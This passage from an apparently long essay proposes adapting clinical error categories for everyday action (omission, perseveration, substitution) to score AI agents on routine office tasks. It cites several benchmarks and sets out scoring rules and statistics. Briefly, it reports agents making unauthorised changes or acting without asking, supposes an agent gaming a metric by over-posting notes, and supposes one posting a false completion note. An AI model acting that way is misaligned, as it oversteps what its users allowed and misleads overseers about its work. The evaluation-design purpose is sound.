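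With so many kinds of damage to choose from, some matches would occur by chance. Chance doesn't explain them all, because the researchers compared their results with random baselines and found that the matches depended on how the categories vary together. But a match still doesn't identify the patient's fault. When the researchers confined the damage to the units most involved in naming, the overall matches were about as good as before. Damage in different places may therefore produce the same profile, in which case the profile can't be used to locate the damage.

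Researchers could apply the method to action by damaging an open model with noise while it carries out a simulated breakfast task, then scoring its omissions, perseverations and substitutions. They should choose the damage that matches a patient's performance on one task and test whether it predicts that patient's errors on another. This would be a much harder test than finding a match among thousands of candidates, especially as patients' performance on different everyday tasks can be unrelated. It would also test mechanism better than role-play does. Hao and colleagues got models to imitate people with impaired flexibility by asking them to, but a model could do that by drawing on descriptions of patients in its training data.

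### What the scores measure in a model

Changing a test's format can change the ability it measures. Repeating a list of digits tests people's memory because the digits disappear, but a model still has them in its context and mainly copies them. Hou and colleagues found that models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When asked to reverse three digits, models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%. In a test by Haznitrama and colleagues, participants search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they know to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when the test used images alone and 0.989 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information. The lower score mostly reflects difficulty reading the images rather than a working-memory deficit.

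Models may also have read about famous tests during training. To check this, Hao and colleagues disguised the card test as a task of classifying alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The models again did badly when answering at once and well when reasoning first, so they hadn't just memorised the original cards. They could still have learned the general strategy from descriptions of the test, because the disguised version followed the same logic.

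The wording of a prompt also affects results. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B was less accurate on a Stroop task when told to ignore the written word than when given a shorter prompt that didn't mention the word. In a test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn under one description and about one group per turn under the other. A clinician would not expect a sentence in the instructions to change a patient's score that much.

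Even the families into which psychologists sort tests, such as working memory and cognitive control, may not carry over to language models. Hou's team checked whether a model's scores on other tests in the same family helped to predict its score on a given test, after accounting for the model's general level. The psychologists' families did no better than random groups of the same size. A low Stroop score is therefore poor evidence that a model will fail other tests of control, and even weaker evidence that it will skip a step when packing a lunchbox.

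It would matter more to engineers if the scores predicted failure in real work. There is evidence of this kind for the NAT, whose scores in hospital correlated with patients' independence six months later. None of the results described here shows that a card-sorting or Stroop score predicts an agent's failures on long tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues found that their scores correlated with standard benchmarks of general capability, but more capable models tend to do better on most tests. A useful score would have to predict failures among models of similar general ability, and a perseveration score would have to predict repeated steps better than it predicts omissions.

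## How could an everyday-action test for agents be built and scored?

A test can stay close to real work by using a whole task, as the NAT does with breakfast. The nearest equivalent in AI research is *HelpMeOut*, in which a program labels errors in simulated household tasks using the clinical categories. But the models in this benchmark only follow a simulated person who is making coffee or packing a bag, and must report when something goes wrong. Their scores measure how well they notice someone else's errors, not how often they would make such errors themselves. The benchmark is still a good starting point because it turns the clinical descriptions into rules that a program can check.

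### From clinical descriptions to rules

*HelpMeOut* contains 20,000 episodes based on 50 household tasks, and 12,000 of the episodes contain errors. Each episode is a list of actions, such as picking up a spoon or opening a cupboard, and episodes with errors average about 25 steps. The observer receives the name of the task, the starting position of every object and the actions so far. Unlike a NAT examiner, it doesn't receive a list of the required steps, so it must work them out from the task's name.

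Each of the nine categories has one rule for what counts as an error and another for identifying the step at which the error becomes visible.

| Category | What counts | Step that dates the error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never doing a whole subtask | The person declares the task finished |
| Sequence (order error) | Doing two steps in the wrong order, such as buttering bread before toasting it | The step done out of order |
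| Anticipation | Storing, serving or packing an item before preparing it | Usually the step that puts the item in its final place |
| Perseveration | Repeating a once-only action after doing something else | The repeated action |
| Object substitution | Using a similar object in place of the right one | First use of the wrong object |
| Tool substitution | Using a similar tool in place of the right one | First use of the wrong tool |
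| Action addition | Putting an unrelated item in the task's container | The step that puts it there |
| Capture | Doing a required action to an unrelated kind of object | That action |
| Spatial misreach | Opening a storage place the task never uses and taking nothing | Leaving that place |

The program scores omissions only at the end of the task, because an agent that hasn't added the milk yet may still add it. If a missing step leads to a visible error earlier, the program labels that error instead. For example, putting a shirt away unironed counts as an anticipation, and the missing ironing isn't also counted as an omission. This prevents the double counting that the NAT's longer score sheet allows.

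Two of the categories would need to change for agents. The rule for "capture" leaves out habit, which is central to the term's usual meaning. It describes substituting an object that is not similar to the right one, whereas Norman's driver accidentally switched to a more familiar task. A rule against spatial misreaches would penalise an agent for opening a folder to see what was in it, which is often a sensible way to find a file.

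### How the program decides what goes wrong

The generator starts with a correct episode and goes through its subtasks in order. For each one it calculates an activation, a number that represents how strongly the person still holds the goal:

uₖ = 0.48 × 0.8ᵏ + noise

Here k is the number of preceding subtasks, so it is 0 for the first. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the activation is below 0.30, the program deletes the subtask. Otherwise, it has a 12% chance of adding a commission error, chosen from the kinds possible at that point.

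For the first subtask, the activation before noise is 0.48, so an omission requires noise below −0.18. Noise falls that low, more than 1.8 standard deviations below its mean, about 4% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Subtask | Activation before noise | Distance from the threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (k = 0) | 0.480 | 1.80 above | 4% |
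| Second (k = 1) | 0.384 | 0.84 above | 20% |
| Third (k = 2) | 0.307 | 0.07 above | 47% |
| Fourth (k = 3) | 0.246 | 0.54 below | 71% |

At these odds, a person would complete four subtasks without an omission only 12% of the time, and would omit 1.4 subtasks on average. The released episodes are probably much milder. Those with errors average 1.07 errors each, counting all kinds, and the researchers selected them from a larger pool so that each category had roughly its intended share.

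They based those shares on 130 patients with strokes, head injuries or dementia, then made some adjustments for the simulator. The simulated person therefore blends several patient groups and may not resemble any one of them. The generator also assumes that fading goals cause omissions and weak control causes commission errors, so the results can't count as evidence for that assumption.

### How well people and models spot the errors

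The researchers tested people and language models on 60 episodes, half of them faulty. The table shows where each observer first raised an alarm. The middle columns cover the 26 episodes with an error before the end, and the last column covers the 30 correct ones. One episode therefore changes a figure by three or four percentage points. The remaining alarms came too early or too late.

| Observer | Alarm at the right step | No alarm | False alarm in a correct episode |
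|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 12% | 17% |
| Best trained monitor | 23% | 73% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 46% | 15% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 42% | 8% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most tasks go well. If 10 of 100 tasks contained an error, then at the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 5 alarms at the right step and 27 false ones, while people would raise about 7 at the right step and 15 false ones. Newer models may do better.

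*HelpMeOut* reports results by category only for the trained monitors, which the researchers ran on 500 episodes. Given one episode with an order error and one correct episode, the best monitor rated the faulty one as more suspicious 89% of the time. The figure was 52% for object substitutions and 50% for tool substitutions, the latter no better than guessing. In 39 episodes with substitutions, the monitor never raised its first alarm at the right step, probably because spreading jam looks wrong only to an observer who knows that the task calls for butter.

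One comparison program had a formal description of each task's goal and a planner that could work out how to reach it, but it still raised a false alarm in 62% of correct episodes. This happened because it treated detours from its plan as signs of trouble, and people rarely take the shortest route. A scorer for agents should therefore have the full list of requirements but not assume a particular route.

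The errors are also somewhat artificial. Every faulty episode has to be physically possible, so the benchmark leaves out failures in which one lapse blocks a later step, such as pouring from a kettle that was never filled. The correct episodes contain none of the harmless repetition of real life, which makes extra actions easier to spot. Two clinical experts reviewed 24 episodes without seeing the labels. They found 10 of the 12 errors plausible but chose the same category as the program for only 8 of the 12. Since the experts and the program disagreed on a third of these labels for kitchen tasks, a test for agents will need very explicit rules.

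### An illustrative office task

The following task is invented, and no agent has attempted it. An agent works for a design company and can use its files, billing service, email and project database. A manager asks it to close November for one client and then open December. The manager also sets a standing rule that the agent must post a note in the team log after finishing each part.

| Step | Look-alike | Order rule | Once only |
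|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter November's hours on the invoice | October's timesheet | | |
| 2. Enter the hourly rate | Last year's price list | | |
| 3. Charge the client | A client with a similar name | After steps 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 4. Email the client the next meeting date | The client's former contact | | Yes |
| 5. Add November's hours to the annual report | | | |
| 6. Post "November closed" | | After steps 1–5, before steps 7–9 | |
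| 7. Create the December project | | | |
| 8. Set its budget | | | |
| 9. Assign the team | | | |
| 10. Post "December open" | | After steps 7–9 | |

Each run gives the agent 10 chances to omit a step, 4 to use a look-alike, 3 to break an order rule and 2 to repeat a once-only action. Steps 8 and 9 also have to follow step 7, but that rule doesn't count as a chance for error because the database would reject both steps if the project didn't exist.

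The instructions must make clear which object is the right one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Some tasks included look-alike objects, and in others the request fitted two objects equally well. Agents made an unauthorised change in 7.8% of runs on the look-alike tasks. On the ambiguous tasks, where they should have asked first, they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. Mixing the two kinds of task would make object substitutions seem far more common than they are. Human annotators checked 13 of the ambiguous tasks and agreed that the agent needed to ask in only 10, so task designers can misjudge whether a task is clear.

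The notes in the team log correspond to the NAT's bell. Before posting the November note, the agent may read December's files but not change them, just as a patient may look over the table before ringing. The NAT scores a late ring and a missing ring the same way, but a test for agents can score a late note as an order error and a missing note as an omission.

The NAT has no penalty for ringing the bell too often, and an agent could exploit that by posting a note after every step. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, offer a solution. Their benchmark adapts a clinical test of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment later on. The agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps, with tasks that become due at certain times or events, and its score is

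F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of actions done when due, FP the number done when not due, and FN the number missed. In the office task, an agent that posted a note after each of the eight other steps would post the two notes that were due and six that were not. It would miss none but score only 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.40.

The best setup in Liu and Gabriel's tests scored 65.1%. Reminding agents every 30 minutes to check for due tasks helped them catch some hidden cues but also led to many needless actions. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) later reported a new best result on the benchmark with agents that had a separate store for pending intentions. Such a test therefore measures the model together with the software around it, and any report of the score should describe both.

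### Scoring from what changed

The scorer should check what the agent changed, not what it wrote about the changes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes a run in which an agent produced a good briefing on competitors but saved the appointments and notes as files, when the task called for entries in the calendar and notes apps. Someone who read only the files could think the agent had done everything. In the clinical scheme this is an omission, because the agent never created the required entries.

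A scorer can find changes by comparing the system before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* lists the records that a task should add, delete or alter, and how many of each. The agent fails if there is any change not on the list, except in fields the designers chose to ignore, such as timestamps. This catches missing steps, wrong targets and unrequested extras, whatever route the agent took. But it can't show the order of the steps or detect anything that leaves no trace at the end. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action.

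The test therefore also needs a timestamped log of every change. For each required effect, Li counts how many times it happened during the run (x) and how many of those instances remain at the end (ℓ). If an agent makes the same charge twice and refunds one, x is 2 and ℓ is 1, so the log still shows the repetition.

A program could then score the office task with five rules:

- An omission is a required change that the agent never made.
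- An order error is a change that came before another change it should have followed.
- A substitution is the right kind of change with the look-alike's value or target.
- A repetition is a once-only effect with x greater than 1.
- An addition is a change that none of the task's requirements explains.

The substitution rule works only if the look-alikes contain different values, because otherwise the log couldn't show which price list the agent had used. Opening the old price list is not an error, just as a patient may pick up the pruning shears and put them down again. The scorer also has to compare each value with the request, because a wrong value can be correctly formatted. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 paper, found that when such a value reached a tool, agents failed two-thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. They rarely tried again with the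 right value.

The scorer should count errors even if the agent later repairs them, as in the NAT, but should also record the repairs. An agent that enters last year's rate and corrects it before charging the client has made a substitution error and then noticed it. Changes in a preview or test mode should not count as errors, because they are like closing the empty gift box to see whether the paper fits.

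These scores should stay separate from whether the agent reached its goal. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately checks the final result, whether the agent followed the rules, and whether evidence supports what it reported. In the office task, an agent that posted "November closed" without charging the client would fail on the result, and its false note would need a separate mark.

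### Counting only the chances an agent had

Unlike the NAT's adjusted error rates, an agent's error rate should leave out errors the agent never had a chance to make. For example, an agent that charged nobody had no chance to charge the wrong client. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of rule that makes this possible. Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies at a given step, and an assertion, which the step either satisfies or violates. If the rule doesn't apply, the program skips it.

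They use these rules to find the step that doomed a failed run, but the same structure can produce adjusted rates:

rate = (violations ÷ times the guard applied) × 100

For the wrong-client error, the guard is that the agent has charged someone, and the assertion is that it charged the right client. Each run in which the agent charges someone counts as one chance to make this error. For omissions, the guard is that the run has ended, so every required step counts as a chance to omit one.

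Runs that end early can inflate the omission count. In another case from *STAGE-Claw*, an agent timed out after reading its input files and before producing anything. In the office task, that single failure would count as ten omissions. The scorer should report such runs separately, or a slow agent could appear to have forgotten steps it never had time to reach.

### Fifty invented runs

Suppose an agent attempts the office task 50 times, with the results below. For simplicity, the table counts every chance that the task offered.

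| Error | Count | Share of all errors | Chances | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 20 | 44% | 50 × 10 = 500 | 4.0 |
| Order error | 9 | 20% | 50 × 3 = 150 | 6.0 |
| Substitution | 10 | 22% | 50 × 4 = 200 | 5.0 |
| Repetition | 6 | 13% | 50 × 2 = 100 | 6.0 |

Omissions are the most common error, at 44% of the total, but they have the lowest adjusted rate. The agent left out 1 in 25 required steps, while it broke about 1 in 17 order rules and repeated about 1 in 17 once-only actions. The counts are useful for estimating how many errors the company will have to fix, but the rates are better for comparing the agent's weaknesses, or for comparing this task with one that has a different number of steps.

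Counting only the chances the agent reached would change little here. If 8 of the 20 omissions were steps with look-alikes, the divisor for substitutions would fall from 200 to 192, and the rate would rise from 5.0 to 5.2. The correction would matter much more for an agent that often gave up halfway.

The bigger problem is chance. Even if all the opportunities were independent, the 95% intervals would be 2.6 to 6.1 for omissions and 3.2 to 11.0 for order errors, so fifty runs are too few to show that the agent is worse at order than at completing steps. The researchers would need about 450 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 4 and 6.

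In practice they would need even more, because errors in the same run tend to go together. Two runs that stopped before the first step would account for all 20 omissions. Li faced a similar problem with runs based on the same task, and adjusted the sample size with a standard formula:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of observations, m is the average number in each group, and ρ is how strongly observations in a group resemble each other. With 10 chances per run and a ρ of 0.1, the 500 chances to omit a step would provide only about as much information as 263 independent ones. Repeating one task also doesn't show how the agent would do on others, so ten different tasks with 45 runs each would be more informative than 450 runs of a single task.

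### Valid orders and harmless repetition

The office task has 80 valid orders. The agent can do steps 1 to 5 in any order as long as the charge comes after both the hours and the rate, which allows 40 orders. Once the project exists, the agent can set the budget and assign the team in either order, which doubles the total. A scorer that compared each run with a single reference order would mark the other 79 valid orders as wrong.

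The scorer should therefore store only the order rules that matter. People can write these for a small task, but they may include a rule out of habit, such as always sending emails last. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), which infers order rules from records of past runs, suggests checking the rules by counting how many successful runs obey all of them. If many successful runs break a rule, it is probably too strict. But a run can succeed even if its order was unsafe. For example, an agent could charge the client before entering the hours, then correct the amount. So someone who knows the work should look at the runs that break a rule before deleting it.

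Scoring repetition takes similar care, because many repeats are harmless. In this task, only the charge and the email count as once-only actions, because the client would notice a second charge or email.

The clinical rule for perseveration also needs to change. In the NAT and *HelpMeOut*, a repeated action counts as perseveration only if the person did something else in between. That makes sense for sugar, where two spoonfuls in a row may be a matter of taste. But a second charge should count even if it comes straight after the first.

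Sometimes an agent has a good reason to repeat a charge, for example if the billing service reports that the first one failed. *RetryBench* (2026) separates whether the agent was justified in trying again from whether a duplicate resulted. An agent that resends a charge without checking has taken an unjustified risk even if no duplicate results. The basic version of the office task should avoid this complication by having every service give a clear answer.

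A separate condition can then use unclear answers, with the scorer checking for omissions as well as repetitions. Zhu and colleagues made a service return an ambiguous status the first time an agent tried to change something. In 235 of 310 such runs, the agent neither successfully checked whether the change had gone through nor successfully retried it. The 15 open-weight models completed 14 of 180 tasks when the change had not gone through, compared with 67 of 180 when it had.

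### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers could look for the causes of an agent's errors by changing the task, as others did with the patient HG. Three changes would suit the office task.

Test designers could add or remove the look-alikes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 21% to 22% of runs when the target was linked to other records or spread across several tools, and in 9% to 11% of runs in the other settings. But those groups contained different tasks, so the settings may not have caused the difference. Running the office task with and without the old price list, with everything else the same, would show more clearly whether look-alikes cause errors. If only substitutions increased when the list was present, the agent would have trouble choosing between similar objects. If omissions and order errors increased too, the extra file might be making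 the whole task harder.

Testers could also interrupt the agent, to test Botvinick and Plaut's prediction that interruptions are most disruptive in the middle of a subtask. The manager might ask for a phone number partway through an invoice, when the agent has entered the hours but not the rate, or just after the agent has finished it. The request must not change the job, because the aim is to test whether the agent can keep to its original goal. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web agents with additions, revisions and retractions. These are realistic, but they test whether the agent can adopt a new goal.

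Each version needs many runs, because an agent can behave differently from one run to the next. Zhu and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in two versions, one with all the right information from the start and one with a correction that arrived partway through. In 52 of 360 pairs, the agent succeeded when it had the right information from the start and failed when the correction came later. In 20 pairs, the opposite happened. They ran each version only once per model, so some of these differences may have had nothing to do with the correction.

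Finally, researchers could make the task longer, either by adding steps or by filling the agent's context with unrelated material. More steps create more chances for error, which the adjusted rates account for. Unrelated material leaves the number of chances unchanged, so any rise in errors must come from the material itself. *TriggerBench* (2026) added unrelated conversations to the context of GPT-4o, now an old model, until the context reached 100,000 tokens. The model still answered correctly at least 98% of the time when asked directly about an earlier constraint, but the rate at which it acted on the constraint without a reminder fell from over 90% to under 40%.

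The office task could include the same comparison. After an agent misses a note, researchers could copy the run up to that point and ask the copy what the standing rule was. If it answers correctly, the rule was still available and the agent failed to use it. The notes suit this test because they come at the end of each part. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models followed formatting instructions less often when they also had a problem to solve, and that compliance fell most for instructions about how to end an answer.

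Longer versions would also show whether agents forget the way *HelpMeOut* assumes. Its simulated person becomes much more likely to omit a subtask the more subtasks come before it. To test this in agents, researchers could list the independent subtasks in a different order in each run and plot omissions against position. If the order stayed the same, a subtask omitted because it was difficult might seem to have been forgotten because of its position.

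### Checking the scorer

Errors in the scoring rules can easily look like errors by the agent. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* compared stored answers with users' requests and found that the two contradicted each other in 38% of the tasks it could check. Zhu and colleagues guarded against scoring errors by writing a second scoring program and confirming that it gave the same result for every goal. People can also check a program's scoring. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators judged a sample of changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the program on 72 of them, but had no clear majority on some others.

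A more direct check is to give the scorer runs with known errors. Li wrote scripted agents that each followed a fixed rule, such as resending every request that timed out, and confirmed that the benchmark graded them correctly. A program modeled on the generator in *HelpMeOut* could do this on a larger scale. It could take a correct log of the office task, introduce one error by deleting a step, swapping two steps, changing a client or duplicating a charge, and then test whether the scorer finds that error and no others. It should also produce all 80 valid orders, with harmless repeats added, to check that the scorer accepts them.

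## Do the clinical categories diagnose agents better than existing lists?

The clinical categories probably give more consistent scores than existing lists of agent errors when everyone knows which steps a task requires. They are less useful for finding causes, because most of them describe what an agent did, while many existing categories describe why it did it. Engineers most need to know which scheme better helps them choose remedies, and nobody seems to have tested that.

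### Agreement between scorers

Error labels are not much use if two scorers label the same error differently. The NAT's scorers usually agreed on whether a patient had made a given error, but the two models that classified errors for Rahman and colleagues often gave the same error different specific labels.

People also disagree about agents' errors. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs in which several agents worked together on web tasks. Three trained annotators sorted the failures into four categories: breaking a constraint, repeating without progress, leaving a problem in the environment unresolved, and acting inconsistently with the plan. Even with so few options, their kappa was 0.62. All three agreed on the step at which to intervene in 74% of the runs.

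Bi and colleagues tried to make the labels more reliable by writing a rule for each of ten kinds of failure. They tested their method on failures they had planted in successful runs, so they knew the correct labels. It named the right kind in 42% to 46% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% for a model that was given only the whole run and the list. This is a large improvement, but the method still mislabeled more than half of the failures.

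Some rules are much easier to apply than others. A program can count how many times an agent charged a customer, but it takes judgment to decide whether the agent overlooked something it had read earlier. Barke and colleagues turned their list into yes-or-no questions, which vary in the same way. For one question, a program can check whether the agent attempted a tool call. For another, the scorer has to read all the evidence available up to a given step to decide whether a claim is absent from it.

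The best argument for the clinical categories is that most of them are easy to check. But the NAT's scorers also work from itemised lists for three fixed tasks, an advantage that doesn't depend on the categories. When two clinical experts labelled errors in *HelpMeOut* without such a list, they chose the same category as the program in only 8 of 12 cases. An existing list of error categories might do nearly as well as the clinical one if it had equally detailed rules for a fixed task.

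### Comparing rates across tasks

An agent that often picks the wrong file may be error-prone, or its task may contain many files with similar names. Opportunity-adjusted error rates, which divide the number of errors by the number of chances to make them, help to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent makes 4 substitutions in a task with 40 look-alikes and 2 in a task with 10. It makes more errors in the first task, but its error rate is 10% there and 20% in the second.

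This adjustment is also possible without the clinical tests. Wang, Feng and colleagues could calculate similar rates for each stage of a research task, because every span belongs to a stage. They also labeled each error with a fault, such as an unsupported commitment, but correct spans have no fault label, so fault rates have no obvious denominator. Rates are easier to calculate for clinical categories because the task fixes how many steps an agent can omit or actions it can wrongly repeat.

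A simpler way to compare agents is to give them all the same tasks. Wang, Feng and colleagues did this with three models and found that GPT-5's first errors were the most likely to involve evidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the most likely to involve constraints in the question. An existing list can therefore reveal differences between agents without adjusting for opportunities. The adjustment is more useful when the tasks differ, as when a company compares this month's work with last month's.

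Even then, two tasks with the same number of chances for error can differ in difficulty. Two clients whose names differ by one letter are easier to confuse than two whose names are only somewhat similar, yet each pair counts as one chance. Clinicians avoid much of this problem by giving everyone the same objects in the same positions.

A more serious objection is that clinical tests use familiar routines, which Bettcher and colleagues call "overlearned", while agents often face problems with no agreed list of steps. Without such a list, an evaluator can't identify omitted steps or count the chances for error. However, a lot of office work is routine, and a user can spell out the steps. This makes the categories reasonable for tasks like monthly invoicing, but the objection still applies when an agent has to find an unknown bug.

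### From category to cause

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a visible action can be. It gave agents control of a simulated robot arm and 40 tasks, each with a hidden feature that defeats the usual approach. In one task, a key turns only counterclockwise, but most agents first try clockwise. If an agent kept turning it clockwise, a clinical scorer would record a perseveration, although the underlying problem would be a false belief about the lock.

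Xie and colleagues distinguish "slips", which an agent can fix by trying again, from "traps", which need a new strategy. Their definition of "slip" is narrower than Norman's, but it is closely tied to the remedy. GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 86.7% within three. When the researchers revealed the hidden cause, most of the errors by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disappeared. Weaker models also had trouble carrying out the movements, so different agents could fail the same task for different reasons. The researchers chose tasks with traps, so these results don't show how common traps are in ordinary work.

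The same problem appears in text-based work, where about two-thirds of agents' action errors follow from an earlier error. A count of visible errors would therefore mostly describe the consequences of earlier ones. Researchers could classify only the first error in each run, but someone would have to find it. They could also test agents on tasks with every step spelled out, so that planning affects the result less. Clinicians similarly use everyday tasks such as making toast and coffee. The remaining errors would be better evidence of how an agent carries out a plan, but they would exclude the planning errors that start many failures.

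The clinical evidence also has a weakness, because a patient's mix of errors may depend mostly on how severe the impairment is. The best evidence against this is the contrast between Parkinson's dementia and Alzheimer's, but that is a difference between groups, and an engineer can't use it to work out why a particular agent charged a customer twice.

Existing lists include categories named for causes, such as "false assumption" and "misdiagnosed cause". Such a label is a reader's interpretation until someone changes the supposed cause and checks whether the error goes away. Readers can also disagree about which error in a chain is the cause. Bi and colleagues' method is meant to find the error that best explains the final failure, but one of their test sets mostly marks the first mistake. With GPT-5.1, the method often chose a later step in the same chain of errors than the marked one.

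The kind of failure also varies by chance. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks from the beginning with the same settings, only 68% of the new runs had the same failure. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the error and let the agents continue, the failure recurred 81% of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Under either scheme, a label from one run is therefore poor evidence of a lasting weakness.

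### A remedy for people with dementia

Clinicians have tested at least one remedy for a particular kind of failure. Bettcher and colleagues (2011) tried to reduce slips, as opposed to planning errors, in people with dementia. Thirty-eight people took the NAT twice, one to four weeks apart. One session used the standard layout. For the other, the researchers arranged the objects in order of use, set the distractors apart and added a reminder to check the work. They balanced session order so that practice would not favour either layout.

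| Measure | Standard layout | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors, including microslips | 18.2 | 13.2 |
| Share of errors detected | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Share of detected errors corrected | 82.5% | 78.7% |

The changed layout reduced errors by more than a quarter, but the small changes in detection and correction could easily be due to chance. Bettcher and colleagues suspected that the layout had removed many slips and left errors caused by lost knowledge of the task. Such errors are harder to notice because the result matches what the person intended. A test of executive control, in which people list words beginning with a given letter, gives this idea some support. People who listed more words detected a larger share of their errors in the standard layout (a correlation of 0.33), but not in the changed one (−0.01).

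The study supports matching remedies to the causes of errors more than to their categories. Someone might leave milk out of coffee because they were distracted or because they no longer know it belongs there. Both errors are omissions, but only the distracted person is likely to benefit from a tidier table. The researchers gave everyone the same layout and compared total errors, so they didn't test whether error profiles could predict which patients would benefit.

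An equivalent remedy for agents would be to show them only the tools and files needed for the current subtask. This might reduce object substitutions and capture errors, but it would probably not help an agent that misunderstood the task.

### Remedies matched to agents' failures

Engineers already pair kinds of failure with remedies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends hard limits for endless loops and summaries for histories that outgrow the context window. But the remedy for one failure may cause another. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, summarising older material made loops more common.

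Other systems intervene during or between runs. *Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts an agent's recent problems into invalid actions, lack of progress, and faulty reasoning or unsupported assumptions. Its "progress" category includes repeating steps and stopping at the wrong time, which clinicians would separate into perseverations and omissions. *AgentTether* (2026) turns the diagnosis of a failed run into general advice for the next one, such as using an account that is eligible for savings. The advice leaves out exact values so that the agent doesn't just copy an answer.

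Luan and colleagues provide the most relevant results on repair. Their system looks for a suspicious step, replays the run up to that point and continues with an instruction that depends on the category of error. For repetition, for example, the agent is told to take an action that makes progress. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.2% of the failures, compared with 6.9% for up to three complete reruns and 3.7% for a single intervention at a random step.

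This is a good result for targeted repair, but it doesn't show that the categories helped, because the random interventions lacked both the right location and the matching instruction. There was no comparison with interventions at the suspicious step that used the same general instruction for every failure. A repair can also succeed by luck. In one of the complete reruns, the agents couldn't find Chicago's snowfall records, guessed a rate of 30% from general weather patterns and got the right answer.

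Bi and colleagues tested diagnosis but not repair, so their more accurate labels don't settle the question either.

Whether clearing an agent's history helps does seem to depend on the failure. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that in ALFWorld's household tasks, adding invalid actions and their error messages to the history lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral text of the same length. Removing failed actions improved later success. But Xie and colleagues found that robot agents did better when they kept the history of a failed attempt than when a fresh agent started over.

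The two results are compatible. A command rejected for a typing error contains little that the agent will need later, but a key that won't turn is the only clue to how the lock works. Clinicians might call repeated attempts at either one perseveration. An engineer deciding whether to clear or keep the history needs to know whether the failed action revealed something useful.

External records and checklists have had mixed results. Adding a ledger of past actions to summaries did not reduce loops in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Xie and colleagues prompted a robot agent to probe objects, check each subgoal and revise its strategy after a failure. This setup had the highest success rate of those they compared, but every agent received the same prompts whatever its errors, so the result is evidence for a good general remedy.

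### What a category adds to a located error

Once an engineer knows which step went wrong, categorizing the error is useful only if it changes what happens next. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 50 short text games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it. If a command was invalid, the model received one of four kinds of feedback and tried again, with up to four attempts in total.

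| Feedback | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 | 8 |
| An error label, the location and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The location, the rejected command and valid alternatives | 35 | 29 |
| The same three facts plus an error label, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

Valid alternatives more than doubled the number of wins, while the label added almost nothing. But the label had little chance to help, because it only identified the command as invalid, which the original message already did. A label that distinguishes a forgotten step from a false belief might be more useful. Both models are also small and old by late 2026 standards.

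Two other studies suggest that the kind of error sometimes matters. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. The agents may have reused the earlier fix, or some types may be easier to recover from, so an agent that recovers from one such error is likely to recover from the next.

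Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, gave an agent a memory of past corrections to database queries and used a coarse failure type to help choose which to retrieve. The memory raised accuracy from 66.3% to 69.8% on one set of questions and from 47.4% to 48.4% on another. How useful the failure type was varied between the sets, while experience with the same database helped more consistently.

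Engineers can also improve results without any categories. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to mark each step of a run as right or wrong. They used it to rate several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and kept the attempt it rated most likely to be correct. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, rated the attempts instead, success reached 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller in software repair (2.4 percentage points) and biological data analysis (3.1 points).

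Scout chose among finished attempts and repaired none of them, so its success doesn't show that a right-or-wrong mark is enough to fix an error. Choosing the best of several attempts also works only when the discarded attempts have no lasting effects, which is true of writing a program but not of charging a client. When attempts do have lasting effects, an engineer needs to prevent or repair the error, and a category could help with that.

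The benefit of a category can be expressed as a number. Let pₖ be the share of failures in category k, and let s(k, r) be the chance that remedy r fixes a failure in that category. Then:

gain = Σₖ pₖ × maxᵣ s(k, r) − maxᵣ Σₖ pₖ × s(k, r)

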